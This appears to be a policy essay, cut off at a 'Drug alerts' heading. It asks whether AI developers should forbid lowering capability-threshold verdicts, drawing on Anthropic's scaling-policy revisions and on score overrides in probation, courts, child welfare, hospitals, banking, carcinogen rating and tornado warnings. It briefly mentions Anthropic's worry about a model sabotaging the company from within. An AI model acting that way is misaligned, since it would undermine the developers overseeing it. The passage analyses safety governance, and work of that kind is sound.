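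If staff are more cautious than the board, an upward-only rule gives them freedom where they are likely to misuse it. Suppose the board wants a verdict of "reached" once the chance that an AI has the capability is 10%, but staff want it at 4%. After a reassuring test result, the chance lies anywhere between 1% and 12%. Staff who can raise verdicts would do so wrongly when the chance is between 4% and 10%, whereas a ban would block correct raises only between 10% and 12%. The harm grows with the square of the range's width, so allowing upward overrides does nine times as much harm as banning them (6² against 2²), and the board should ban them. If the board doesn't know which way its staff lean, delegation theory gives it no general reason to prefer an upward-only rule.

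There is a little evidence that experts have recently underestimated AI's effect on research, even without a financial reason to. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration before it studied Anthropic's data, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Experts' slowness to update could justify a ban on downgrades, just as their self-interest could, because the model requires only that the error has a known direction. But this is one episode, and people who have just been surprised may overcorrect.

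Delegation theory also assumes that the principal sets the limits and can hold the agent to them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final determination and also propose changes to the policy. The board approves those changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so it has some power to act as a separate principal. But if the board shares the executives' interest in a release, no separate principal holds them to an upward-only rule.

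These models also assume the staff already have their information. In practice someone has to collect it, and staff have little reason to look for evidence that an AI model is weaker than its scores suggest if they are banned from using it to lower a determination. The developer would then know less about its false alarms and have less reason to improve the tests that caused them.

### Reporting a best estimate instead

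A critic of the rule might accept everything said about how harmful a missed capability would be and still want experts to report exactly what they believe. Jeffrey (1956) took this position against Rudner in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*. He argued that scientists should say how probable each hypothesis is, rather than accept or reject it, and let other people decide what to do, because the same hypothesis can matter to many decisions with different stakes.

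On this view, experts might report a 30% chance that a model has reached the threshold. The developer could keep detailed logs if the chance is above 5%, ask for an outside review above 20%, and delay the release above 50%, so it would take the first two measures for this model. A yes-or-no verdict would instead trigger all three measures or none. The developer would build caution into its choice of cutoffs, which everyone could see and dispute.

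A verdict that includes a lot of caution is also less useful to outsiders. Before it rewrote its policy in February, Anthropic (2026) had hoped that reaching a threshold would help persuade other companies and governments to act. But its models approached thresholds without clearly passing them. It applied the safeguards as a precaution, though its uncertainty left it with a weak case for asking others to do the same. It supported a long laboratory trial on biological risk to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because stronger models were available by the time such studies ended.

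Defenders of the rule can answer that developers' commitments depend on the verdict. Under its May 2025 policy, Anthropic could deploy a model if it was far enough below the thresholds, or if it had passed one and the required safeguards were in place. The current policy's firmer commitments on delays and outside review likewise apply only if Anthropic concludes that a model is over the AI research threshold. A 30% chance that it is over doesn't trigger them. Anthropic may take extra precautions anyway, but it hasn't promised to. So if experts honestly report that a model is probably below the threshold, their remaining doubts don't commit Anthropic to those precautions.

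This is a good reply under present policies, but it is also a reason to change them. A developer could report its best estimate of a model's capability and separately decide whether to treat the threshold as reached, as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 4. An upward-only rule could then apply to that decision but not to the estimate. Otherwise the developer may count the same caution twice. If experts round an 8% chance up to 15% to be safe, and the developer has already set its cutoff at 10% because a miss is much worse than a false alarm, the model gets safeguards that its actual risk doesn't justify.

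Reporting probabilities wouldn't remove the problem of incentives, either. Someone who wants a release can turn 12% into 8% as easily as "reached" into "not reached", and the change may be harder to notice. Rudner also anticipated this proposal, and objected that a scientist who reports a probability has to accept that it is about right, which is another judgment that could be wrong.

### Where blocked discretion goes

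If people can't lower a determination, they may try to influence the steps that lead to it. Criminologists have studied a similar problem in sentencing. In 1987, the United States introduced guidelines that greatly limited federal judges' choice of sentence. Critics predicted a "hydraulic" effect: the discretion taken from judges would move to prosecutors, who choose the charges.

Schulhofer and Nagel (1997), in *Plea Negotiations under the Federal Sentencing Guidelines*, estimated that lawyers got around the guidelines in roughly 20% to 35% of cases that ended in a guilty plea, for example by dropping charges or agreeing on a version of the facts that led to a shorter sentence. Bjerk (2005), in *Making the Crime Fit the Penalty*, found a similar reaction to "three strikes" laws, which require very long sentences for repeat offenders. Prosecutors became more likely to reduce a felony charge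 to a misdemeanour when a felony conviction would have triggered the law.

But *Charging and Plea Bargaining Practices Under Determinate Sentencing* (Miethe, 1987) found little displacement in Minnesota, which had introduced its own guidelines in 1980. Prosecutors' practices were much the same in cases from before and after the change. Even the federal estimate implies that most pleas followed the guidelines. Displacement is therefore a reason to expect a ban on downgrades to work less well, but not to fail entirely.

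It may be easier inside an AI developer than in a court. Judges and prosecutors have different employers, while the same small group at a developer may choose the tests, run them and interpret the results. Defence lawyers and appeal courts also examine what prosecutors do, but few outsiders can see how hard a developer tried to get a high score.

A review Anthropic published in October 2024 gives an idea of how much leeway a company has in choosing and running its tests. Anthropic had tested autonomy with different tasks from those its policy specified, without updating the policy. Some of its tests had also lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic considered the new tasks a better test and thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models. It disclosed these lapses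 itself, and it had no ban on downgrades in force that could have encouraged them.

Choices like these can still affect a determination more than any later override. A model that solves a task on 20% of its attempts has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts. If the cutoff is a 50% success rate, the model falls short when allowed one attempt and passes when allowed ten.

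### Changing the safeguards or the threshold

A developer can also keep a capability determination but change the safeguards it requires. On May 14, 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the threats that ASL-3 security had to withstand. The standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but the new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state.

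Anthropic explained that the change fitted the threats ASL-3 was meant to address. Its main concern about weapons was that large numbers of people would get access to an unguarded model. That was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards) than through theft, and few employees were capable of stealing a model. For AI research, it was mainly worried about a model sabotaging the company from within, which doesn't require theft. These arguments are reasonable, but Anthropic could have made them a year earlier, which makes the timing look suspicious.

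Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025) reported that Anthropic had also changed its 2023 commitment to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. When Opus 4 launched, Anthropic had published capability thresholds for ASL-4 but not the detailed warning-sign tests it had also promised. A spokesperson said that the 2023 policy was outdated and that the company had a rigorous process for changing its commitments. Anthropic had already recorded the change in March 2025. It had decided that thresholds did not fall neatly into levels, and that reviewing all of them whenever it upgraded its safeguards was more sensible.

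The two changes made a cautious verdict less demanding, but they did not help Anthropic avoid one, since the company applied ASL-3 anyway. They may even have made that verdict easier to reach, because a developer has less reason to resist a verdict whose consequences it can manage.

The February 2026 rewrite changed the consequences far more. Anthropic expected that one company might be unable to meet the strictest standards alone. It considered defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that compliance would be easy, but thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy. Instead, it dropped its promise to reduce its own models' risk to an acceptable level whatever other developers did, and turned the strictest requirements into recommendations for the whole industry. An upward-only rule would not have affected this decision, because no capability determination changed.

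Anthropic has also reworded the AI research threshold. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) had one working definition, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) replaced it with two routes to the threshold, substitution and a doubled pace. Versions 3.2 and 3.3 did not change the threshold, and version 3.4 tightened the conditions for a doubled pace.

| Version | Pace required | Further acceleration |
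|---|---|---|
| 3.0 (February 24) | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Not mentioned |
| 3.1 (April 2) | Double the pace expected without significant AI contributions | "Could" follow if the trend continues |
| 3.4 (July 8) | Also double the fastest extended pace seen without such contributions | "Seems likely" to follow if the trend continues |

Suppose an index of AI capabilities rose by ten points a year from 2018 to 2024, with a fastest sustained pace of 12, and would now rise by only eight a year without AI's help. If version 3.0 refers to overall progress, it requires 20 points a year. Version 3.1 requires 16 and version 3.4 requires 24. The April change could therefore make the threshold easier or harder to meet, depending on how fast progress would have been without AI, while the July change could only make it harder.

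Anthropic said on its policy page that version 3.0 could be read as referring to a doubling of either overall progress or researchers' productivity, and that it had always meant overall progress. It called the revision a clarification that did not significantly change the policy, although it wrote in the changelog that the revision involved "some substantive changes" to reflect its intent better. In July, the company said it wanted to exclude cases where AI only makes up for a slowdown from other causes. That explains the new baseline well. In the example, a pace of 16 points a year would be only a third faster than the best earlier pace, which does not look much like the start of runaway self-improvement.

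The timing is again awkward. Version 3.1 appeared in the same month as the determination for Mythos Preview, and version 3.4 took effect one week before the August report's cutoff date for Anthropic's models. METR calculated a value of 1.97 for that report, so even a small change in the baseline could alter the verdict.

But Anthropic declared the threshold met under the stricter wording in November, so any attempt to avoid the threshold by rewording it had failed. Version 3.4 was still the newest when Anthropic updated its policy page on December 2.

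In its May revision, Anthropic both broadened and narrowed the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. The old threshold covered models that could significantly help expert-backed teams cause far more damage than COVID-19. The new one covers damage comparable to COVID-19, but only if the model can replace the scarce experts such a project would otherwise need. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz considers this a reasonable main scenario but worries about the other routes it leaves out.

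He also expects that if a leading developer's model technically crossed a threshold in a way that seemed harmless, the developer would change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He would prefer that developers honour the threshold anyway, because people in a hurry to release a model will find reasons to discount a result. But he doesn't want a ban on loosening the rules, since a developer that could never relax a rule would have to avoid adopting strict ones. He suggests a much higher bar for changes, especially when a decision is pending.

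The same concern applies to an upward-only rule for verdicts. If a developer knows that no one can lower a verdict later, it has a reason to set a high threshold from the start. It may still be better for this pressure to affect the threshold than the testing. Anthropic's board has to approve changes to the policy, and the company publishes each version with a list of differences, so outsiders could see that "could" had been changed to "seems likely". They would be much less likely to notice that testers had given the model one attempt at each task instead of ten.

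## What happened when people overrode scores in other fields

A ban on downgrades is worthwhile only if enough of the downgrades it blocks would have been wrong. AI developers have made too few determinations for anyone to estimate that share. But people in other fields have been overriding scores for decades, and researchers could often compare their decisions with what happened next.

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic argument for overrides in the 1950s. Suppose a formula predicts that a professor will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight, as he does every week. Anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. But Meehl also suspected that people allowed to override a formula would see such exceptions far too often. Whether they do probably depends on what they know that the score leaves out, and on what they stand to gain or lose from the verdict.

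### Probation officers

When someone starts a term of federal supervision in the United States, a probation officer scores them on 15 predictors of reoffending, such as criminal history, employment and drug use. The total places them at one of four risk levels, which guides how closely the officer supervises them. Officers who think the level is wrong can raise or lower it with a supervisor's approval.

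*Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision* (Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten, 2016) compared 58,524 first assessments with arrests over the following year. Officers had changed the tool's risk level in 9.4% of cases, and 98% of the changes were upward. They moved 1,272 people from the lowest level to the highest. Of these, 4.2% had a new arrest within the year, compared with 4.0% of the low-risk people whose level officers had not changed and 32% of those the tool rated high. The pattern was similar for people who started at the middle levels. The officers' upward overrides apparently contained almost no information about who would reoffend.

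Closer supervision may have prevented crimes by the people whom officers moved from the lowest level to the highest, who had about three contacts a month with their officers instead of one. But people whom the tool rated high had about as many contacts, and 32% of them still had a new arrest. If the people whom officers moved up had also had a true risk of 32%, supervision would have had to prevent 87% of their arrests to bring the rate down to 4.2%. It could more easily have hidden a small difference, such as a true risk of 6% instead of 4%.

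Officers rarely moved anyone down, but their few downgrades look better than their upgrades. The study gives arrest rates for 82 people whom officers moved down one level, and six of them had a new arrest. If the officers had picked 82 people at random from the same original levels, about 11 would have had a new arrest. Chance would produce six or fewer about 6% of the time.

Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues later examined 259,571 people over a longer period in *Risk Assessment Overrides* (2020), and their tables support the same conclusion. Officers moved 175 people down to the lowest level, about three-quarters of them from the level just above. Within two years, 9.7% of the 175 had a new arrest, compared with 18.7% of all the people with overrides whom the tool had originally placed one level above the lowest. The officers seem to have recognised people who were safer than their scores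 suggested.

The officers' incentives may explain the difference. An officer who lowers someone's level can expect blame if that person commits a serious crime, so officers probably lowered levels only when they had strong evidence. Raising a level carried little risk for the officer. Cohen and colleagues report that many officers consider people convicted of sex offences untreatable and therefore think the system should err on the side of caution with them.

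### Why the upward overrides did so badly

The 2020 study measured accuracy with the area under the curve (AUC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher risk level than a randomly chosen person who did not, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Among the 27,480 people whose risk levels were overridden, the AUC fell from 0.67 for the original levels to 0.56 for the new ones.

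Most of that damage came from a policy that let officers place anyone convicted of a sex offence at the highest level while they completed a fuller assessment. For these overrides, the AUC fell from 0.66 to 0.51, because nearly everyone ended up at the same level. When officers used their own discretion, the AUC fell only from 0.67 to 0.63.

Even the discretionary overrides often added no new information about risk. More than half of the reasons officers gave for them were factors the tool had already counted, such as drug use and criminal history. Other reasons concerned workload. For example, a person wearing an electronic tag takes more of an officer's time but is not necessarily more likely to reoffend.

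A lower AUC doesn't always mean that an override was a mistake, because AUC measures only how well the levels rank people by their chance of reoffending. A service might reasonably watch some people more closely because a new offence would be especially serious. But that is a reason to change their supervision rather than their risk level, since raising the level makes it less useful to anyone who wants to know how likely they are to reoffend.

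Cohen and colleagues also considered whether closer supervision had lowered the arrest rates of people whom officers moved up. They dismissed this because the overall arrest rate was 15% whether they grouped people by original or adjusted level. But the overall rate had to be the same, because both groupings contain the same people and arrests. The comparison with people whom the tool rated high addresses this possibility better.

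Researchers have found similar results with the Level of Service tools, a widely used family of questionnaires about a person's risk and needs. *Predictive Validity of a General Risk/Needs Assessment Inventory on Sexual Offender Recidivism* (Wormith, Hogg and Guzzo, 2012) studied 26,150 adults in Ontario, including 1,905 convicted of sex offences. Overrides made the tool less accurate on every measure of reoffending. The table compares these results with those of the federal studies and two other Canadian studies, Guay and Parent (2018) and Schmidt, Sinclair and Thomasdottir (2016), both summarised by Cohen and colleagues.

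| People assessed | Share overridden | Direction | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58,524 US adults (2012–2013) | 9.4% | 98% up | People moved up reoffended at their original level's rate |
| 259,571 US adults (2012–2017) | 10.6% | 99% up | AUC fell from 0.67 to 0.56 among those overridden |
| 26,150 adults in Ontario | 16.5% | 90% up | Fell on every measure |
| 3,646 adults in Quebec | 6.5% | 61% down | AUC fell among those overridden |
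| 388 Canadian youths | 74% for sex offences, 42% for others | All up | Fell for violent, non-violent and sexual reoffending |

The two US samples overlap, so they are not independent. The Quebec study is the only one in which most overrides were downward, and accuracy still fell. Its AUC combines overrides in both directions, so the downgrades may have been better than the upgrades. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that downgrades remain accurate once people make them freely.

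*A scoping review and meta-analyses of clinical override use* (2025) combines results from 21 studies of eight tools. In the studies that separately analysed people whose scores were overridden, the average AUC fell from 0.674 before the override to 0.593 after it. This is fairly strong evidence that overrides usually make these tools less accurate. Most of the overrides were upward, so it is mainly evidence against the kind that an upward-only rule permits.

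### Judges who detain against the recommendation

In many US courts, judges see a risk score before deciding whether to release a defendant until trial. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) cites evidence from several jurisdictions that judges often detain defendants despite a recommendation to release them. In Kentucky, judges ignored recommendations of leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones, according to *Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023).

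These overrides are harder to check than the probation officers', because a defendant in jail cannot miss a court date or commit a crime outside. A judge may get bad publicity for releasing someone who then commits a murder, but nobody can point to a particular detained person who would have behaved well. Judges therefore have a reason to be cautious and rarely find out when they were too cautious.

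*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang) partly got around this problem by comparing judges who handled randomly assigned cases. About nine in ten did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, but the rest did better. According to *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), the better judges paid more attention to aggravating circumstances and charges of violence against adults, while the worse ones tended to jail people with an out-of-state address, although such an address did little to predict misconduct. The study covered only 62 judges, so the group that beat the algorithm was very small.

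A score can also be too cautious. In the first randomised trial of such a tool in court, judges followed its recommendations 70% of the time, and seeing them did not significantly change the judges' error rates. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the tool's recommendations would have imposed unnecessary cash bail more often than judges did without it. Forbidding judges to be more lenient than the tool would probably have made their decisions worse.

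People sometimes override a score for reasons other than disagreement about risk. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges in Virginia tended to give some groups more lenient sentences than a sentencing tool advised, and Pruss notes that following the tool would have lengthened young people's sentences. A judge may agree that a 19-year-old is more likely to reoffend than a 50-year-old and still think the younger person deserves a shorter sentence. Similarly, an executive at an AI developer could lower a capability determination because the safeguards seem too expensive, without any evidence that the model is less capable. Unless the executive has to record a reason, that downgrade looks the same as one based on evidence about the model's capabilities.

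### A child welfare hotline that made downgrades harder

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania allows downgrades but makes them harder than upgrades. When someone calls its hotline about suspected child abuse or neglect, a tool gives the case a score from 1 to 20, based on government records. Workers can decide on their own authority to investigate a low-scoring case. But if the tool predicts a very high risk that a child will have to leave home, workers need a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

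De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a period when a technical fault made some of these scores wrong. They could later calculate most of the correct scores and check whether workers had overridden the wrong scores more often.

Workers were somewhat more likely to override the tool when it was wrong. They declined to investigate 43% of the cases that it would not have flagged if it had worked properly, compared with 34% of all flagged cases. So the approval requirement didn't stop downgrades, but workers still investigated 57% of the wrongly flagged cases.

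The workers were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the others. Of the cases they investigated, more than half of the underestimated ones led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others. Both the corrected scores and the later findings supported the workers' decisions to raise cases.

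Unlike many of the probation officers, these workers had evidence the score had missed. They had heard the call, and they could open the original records that the faulty program had misread. They had also made these decisions for years without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that both access to the records and experience helped, but could not separate their effects. The study also does not show that the workers could improve on the tool when it worked properly.

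The workers' incentives were mixed. The county investigated about 45% of eligible cases both before and after it introduced the tool, probably because it lacked the staff to investigate more, so workers had a reason to turn cases away. But turning away the wrong case could leave a child in danger.

### Nurses who worry about a patient

Hospitals use something close to an upward-only rule to decide when to call for help. British nurses, for example, use the score in the Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017). It gives a patient zero to three points for each of six measurements, such as pulse and breathing rate, and adds two points if the patient needs extra oxygen. A total of five triggers an urgent review, and seven triggers an emergency response. But a nurse who is worried should ask for a review whatever the score.

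There is good evidence that nurses' worry adds information to scores based on vital signs. Douw, Huisman-de Waal and colleagues (2016), in *Nurses' 'Worry' as Predictor of Deteriorating Surgical Ward Patients*, asked nurses on three Dutch surgical wards to record whether they were worried and why. Of 3,522 patients, 102 died unexpectedly or needed an unplanned transfer to a unit with more intensive care. A score based on vital signs predicted these events with an AUC of about 0.86. Adding the signs that made nurses worry, such as agitation or a change in breathing, raised the AUC to about 0.91.

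A much larger trial tested a computer system that infers nurses' concern from how they keep records. A worried nurse tends to check a patient more often and write more notes, sometimes before the vital signs change. *Real-Time Surveillance System for Patient Deterioration* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2025) compared wards with and without the system across more than 60,000 hospital stays. Patients on wards with the system had about a 36% lower risk of death. They were also about 25% more likely to have an unplanned transfer to intensive care, so the system made staff more cautious as well as better informed. The trial tested the system as a whole, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the nurses' concern.

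Letting people call for help more freely can add many calls. *Introduction of the Medical Emergency Team (MET) System* (Hillman, Chen and colleagues, 2005) reports a trial in 23 Australian hospitals. In some of them, staff were told to call an emergency team if a patient had abnormal vital signs or if they were worried. These hospitals had 8.7 calls per 1,000 admissions, compared with 3.1 in the others, but they did not have significantly fewer cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned transfers to intensive care. The trial also changed the criteria for vital signs, so it is unclear how many of the extra calls came from worry alone.

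Under Martha's Rule, a recent policy in England, patients and their families can also call for an urgent review. NHS England reported 573 calls in September and October 2024. About half concerned a patient who was deteriorating, and 57, or about one in ten of all calls, led to a change in treatment, such as antibiotics or oxygen. That may still be a good rate, because a missed infection can kill and a review takes few resources.

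Hospitals can tolerate so many false alarms partly because a call only starts a review. The doctor who comes may decide within minutes that the patient is fine, even if the score is high. The rule therefore applies only to the call, and the doctor can overrule the score in either direction. Nurses also gain little from calling without good reason, since they have to justify the call to a busy colleague who may be annoyed. Too many calls can make staff slower to respond, but that is a separate problem.

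The British score has a built-in downgrade for patients with chronic lung disease whose oxygen levels are normally low and who would otherwise trigger alerts constantly. A qualified clinician can put them on a second scale with a lower oxygen target, and must record the decision. The downgrade is based on a known medical reason and affects only the oxygen measurement, so a sudden change in the patient's pulse still counts in full.

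### Bank ratings and the people who want to lend

Banks rate borrowers by how likely they are to default. Under international rules, a large bank may use its own ratings to help calculate the capital it must hold against losses. A loan officer can often override a statistical model's rating. Giving the borrower a better rating is less cautious, so it corresponds to lowering an AI capability determination.

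Regulators have treated these overrides as both a risk and a source of data. The Basel Committee's 2004 framework for bank capital requires banks to identify overrides and track how the loans perform. It also requires that someone who doesn't directly benefit from the loan make or approve the rating. The European Union's Capital Requirements Regulation (2013) goes further, requiring banks to analyse the results of each responsible staff member's overrides, which can help a bank find out whose judgment to trust.

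In guidelines from 2017, the European Banking Authority also told banks to limit how far an override can reduce the estimated risk, but did not require a limit on increases. This is a milder version of the upward-only rule, since it limits reductions without banning them. The guidelines also told banks to set a maximum rate of overrides for each model.

Evidence on loan officers suggests why regulators worry more about overrides that make borrowers look safer. Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2010), in *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm*, studied a bank in Argentina that regularly moved loan officers to new borrowers. When officers expected to keep a borrower, they tended to hold back bad news, which could reflect badly on their earlier decisions. When a colleague was about to take over and might expose the problem, they gave worse ratings, and their ratings predicted defaults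 better.

Loan officers' overrides can go in both directions without reflecting new information. Brown, Schaller and colleagues (2012) studied small-business lending at nine Swiss banks in *Information or Insurance?* Loan officers tended to raise a borrower's rating when the score suddenly fell and lower it when the score suddenly rose, whether the change was temporary or lasting. They seem to have been protecting borrowers from abrupt changes in loan terms more than correcting the model's mistakes.

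Taking away people's power to override a score doesn't necessarily remove their bias from it. In *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates*, Berg, Puri and Rocholl examined more than 240,000 loan applications at a European bank where a model alone decided whether an applicant passed. Loan officers, whose pay depended on how much they lent, could still re-enter an applicant's details. They did so more often when the first score was too low to pass, and some applicants then passed. Loans that took more attempts defaulted more often than their final scores predicted.

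The officers could not change the result, so they changed the inputs. This is direct evidence of the workaround that critics of a ban on downgrades expect. But the researchers could detect it because the bank kept a record of every attempt.

### Cancer hazards and arguments about mechanism

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classifies substances by the strength of the evidence that they cause cancer. Group 1 contains known human carcinogens, Group 2A probable ones and Group 2B possible ones. Group 3 contains substances that IARC cannot classify. If a substance clearly causes cancer in animals, it normally goes into at least Group 2B.

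In the 1990s, IARC began to let its expert groups depart from this default based on a substance's mechanism, meaning how it causes cancer. The groups could place a substance in Group 3 despite clear evidence that it caused cancer in animals if they had strong evidence that the mechanism did not operate in humans. They could also use mechanism to raise a classification.

The best-known downgrade was of DEHP, a chemical that makes plastics flexible. It causes liver tumours in rats and mice, and IARC had put it in Group 2B. In 2000, an expert group concluded that the tumours arose because DEHP activated a receptor called PPARα in the animals' livers. Human livers respond much more weakly to such chemicals, so the group moved DEHP to Group 3.

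The argument depended on DEHP causing the tumours only through this receptor. Ito, Yamanoshita and colleagues (2007) gave DEHP to mice without the receptor, and these mice developed liver tumours too. Other research also suggested that DEHP acts through more than one mechanism. In 2011, a new expert group moved DEHP back to Group 2B.

DEHP was one of several substances that IARC lowered at about the same time:

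| Substance | Original group | Lowered to Group 3 | Mechanism that experts thought did not apply to humans | Later change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saccharin | 2B | 1999 | Crystals in rats' urine | None |
| Atrazine | 2B | 1999 | Hormonal changes in one strain of rat | Raised to 2A in 2025 |
| DEHP | 2B | 2000 | Activation of PPARα | Raised to 2B in 2011 |
| Amitrole | 2B | 2001 | Disruption of thyroid hormones | None |
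| Ethylenethiourea | 2B | 2001 | Disruption of thyroid hormones | None |

IARC later reversed two of these five downgrades, but that doesn't mean 40% were wrong. IARC tends to re-examine a substance when new evidence appears, so the other three may have stayed in Group 3 partly because nobody reviewed them again. A reversal also doesn't show that a substance causes cancer in people. The 2011 DEHP decision, for example, shows only that the reason for the downgrade was inadequate.

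Experts have also used evidence about how a substance causes cancer to raise its classification, and at least one of those decisions has held up well. In 1997, IARC put TCDD, the most toxic form of dioxin, in Group 1 (carcinogenic to humans), although it considered the evidence from human studies limited. By 2009, it had found that evidence sufficient by itself.

Companies that made or used these chemicals had a lot to gain from a downgrade. In *IARC Monographs, Industry Influence, and Upgrading, Downgrading, and Under-Grading Chemicals*, Huff (2002) accused IARC of letting industry influence its decisions. This doesn't establish that the DEHP group was biased, because scientists without ties to industry also found the PPARα argument convincing. But money can affect which arguments look strong before any expert votes, and in 2006 IARC warned its experts that one mechanism may have more support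 because researchers have spent more money studying it. IARC also excluded people with conflicts of interest from the final evaluation, but still let them contribute their knowledge.

### What carries over to AI determinations

The DEHP case is the closest parallel to a downgrade for AI research, because in both cases experts lower the verdict on an alarming test result when they think they understand its cause. In April 2026, for instance, Anthropic attributed an acceleration in its models' progress to advances by human researchers rather than to AI. The DEHP experts in 2000 also had a plausible mechanism and good evidence that it existed, but they wrongly assumed that it explained the whole result. An AI developer that relies on such an argument would therefore need evidence against other explanations as well as evidence for its own.

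The comparison with probation officers depends more on incentives than on the direction of the override. The officers' rare downgrades were probably accurate because a mistake could hurt the officers, whereas raising someone's level was safe. An AI developer's staff may gain from a release, which makes them more like loan officers who want to approve a loan. The probation officers' good record is therefore weak evidence that the staff's downgrades would be accurate.

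Developers have more reason to trust experts who have evidence that the tests missed. The hotline workers and nurses had such evidence, while many probation officers were counting facts already included in the score a second time. An engineer who has worked with a model for months may know about failures that no benchmark measures, and is more likely to improve on the scores than someone who has only read them.

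Other fields could learn how overrides turned out because they had many decisions to study. The larger federal study found only about 250 downgrades in almost 260,000 assessments. A developer that publishes a report every three to six months makes only two to four AI research determinations a year. Suppose a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, so that no more than one downgrade in 11 should be wrong. To show this with 95% confidence, the developer would need 32 correct downgrades in a row, which would take eight years even at four downgrades a year. After ten correct downgrades, the true share of wrong ones could still be as high as 26%.

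A developer also rarely learns whether a determination was right. If nothing goes wrong after a downgrade, the model may have been below the threshold, or it may have been above it without causing harm. If the developer upholds a determination that the model reached the threshold, the safeguards may prevent the harm that would have confirmed it, just as close supervision may prevent a crime.

Unlike people on probation, old AI models can be kept and tested again. A developer that later builds a harder test or better tools can check whether a model it cleared two years earlier could have replaced its research staff. This works less well for the doubled-pace route, because nobody can rerun a year of research without AI.

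Even a good record may not stay relevant for long, because each new AI model is usually more capable than the last, whereas the people probation officers assess probably change little from year to year. Experts who correctly cleared ten models far below a threshold have shown little about whether they would recognise one just above it. Downgrades also become riskier as more models reach the threshold, so the experts' record will be least reliable soon after a run of correct downgrades has made it look strong.

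## The cost of repeated false alarms

An upward-only rule produces more false alarms than a two-way rule with the same tests and experts. The calculations so far have treated every false alarm as equally harmful, but some do far more harm than others, and people may respond differently to the tenth than to the first.

A false alarm leads the developer to spend money and time on unnecessary safeguards or an unnecessary delay. If false alarms are repeated, people may ignore a later alarm that is correct. And if a developer puts the same label on nearly every new model, the label no longer helps anyone tell the models apart.

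False alarms make a verdict of "reached" less informative. Suppose 20% of models have reached a threshold, and a developer gives that verdict to all of them and to 90% of the others. A model with the verdict then has a 22% chance of having reached the threshold, barely above the 20% people would assume without it. An outside reviewer with time to study only a few models would get almost no help from the verdicts in choosing them.

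False alarms may also make people ignore later alarms, a possibility researchers have studied most closely in weather forecasting and medicine.

### Tornado warnings

About three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, meaning no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in force. Forecasters have long worried that false alarms will lead people to stop taking shelter. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false alarm rates. Other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people where the rate was higher. An increase of one standard deviation in the rate (roughly the gap between a typical area and one worse than five-sixths of the country) raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and expected injuries by 14% to 32%.

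They also found that false alarms and the length of advance warning affected casualties by about the same amount. This suggested to them that the National Weather Service could not save lives by accepting more false alarms to catch more tornadoes, or by missing more tornadoes to reduce false alarms. If the same were true of AI, distrust caused by false alarms might offset much of what an upward-only rule gained by reducing misses.

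That study did not observe what people did in response to warnings. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) telephoned 804 people in 17 places within a few weeks of a tornado or a warning and asked whether they had done anything to protect themselves. Where the share of false warnings was ten percentage points higher, the odds that someone had acted were about 18% lower, after adjusting for age, children and other factors. The odds of taking shelter rather than doing nothing were about 39% lower.

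These effects are large, but Trainor and colleagues urged caution, with good reason. The response rate was only 11%. Everyone in a county has the same false alarm figure, so the study in effect compared 17 places rather than 804 people. Respondents also seemed unaware of how often warnings were false, which makes it hard to see how false alarms could have discouraged them. About 65% rated local false alarms at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, and these ratings did not predict what they did.

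*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) reports four online surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. Neither the share of false tornado warnings in a person's county nor the number of warnings predicted whether they reported taking action. On average, respondents thought 39% of warnings were false alarms, but the real figure was about 87%. The surveys could easily have missed an effect of false alarms on behavior, because false alarms were so common almost everywhere. About 30% of respondents lived in counties where every warning over the previous five years had been false.

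The evidence for a cry-wolf effect is mixed, and the size of any effect is very uncertain. Lim and colleagues cite Ripberger and colleagues, who found that missed tornadoes, as well as false alarms, lowered trust in the National Weather Service. An upward-only rule leads to more false alarms but fewer misses, so it could either raise or lower trust overall.

People who distrust an alarm may also delay their response rather than ignore it. After a siren in the town of Carnation repeatedly sounded by mistake, one resident told Nautilus she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real. A government that had seen several false alarms about AI might do the same.

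The people who follow capability determinations closely, such as a developer's own staff, its competitors and government officials, would probably remember which warnings were false. In this respect they are more like doctors who see alerts every day and know a good deal about which ones matter. Households are a poorer comparison because nobody tells them afterwards that a warning was false.

### Drug alerts

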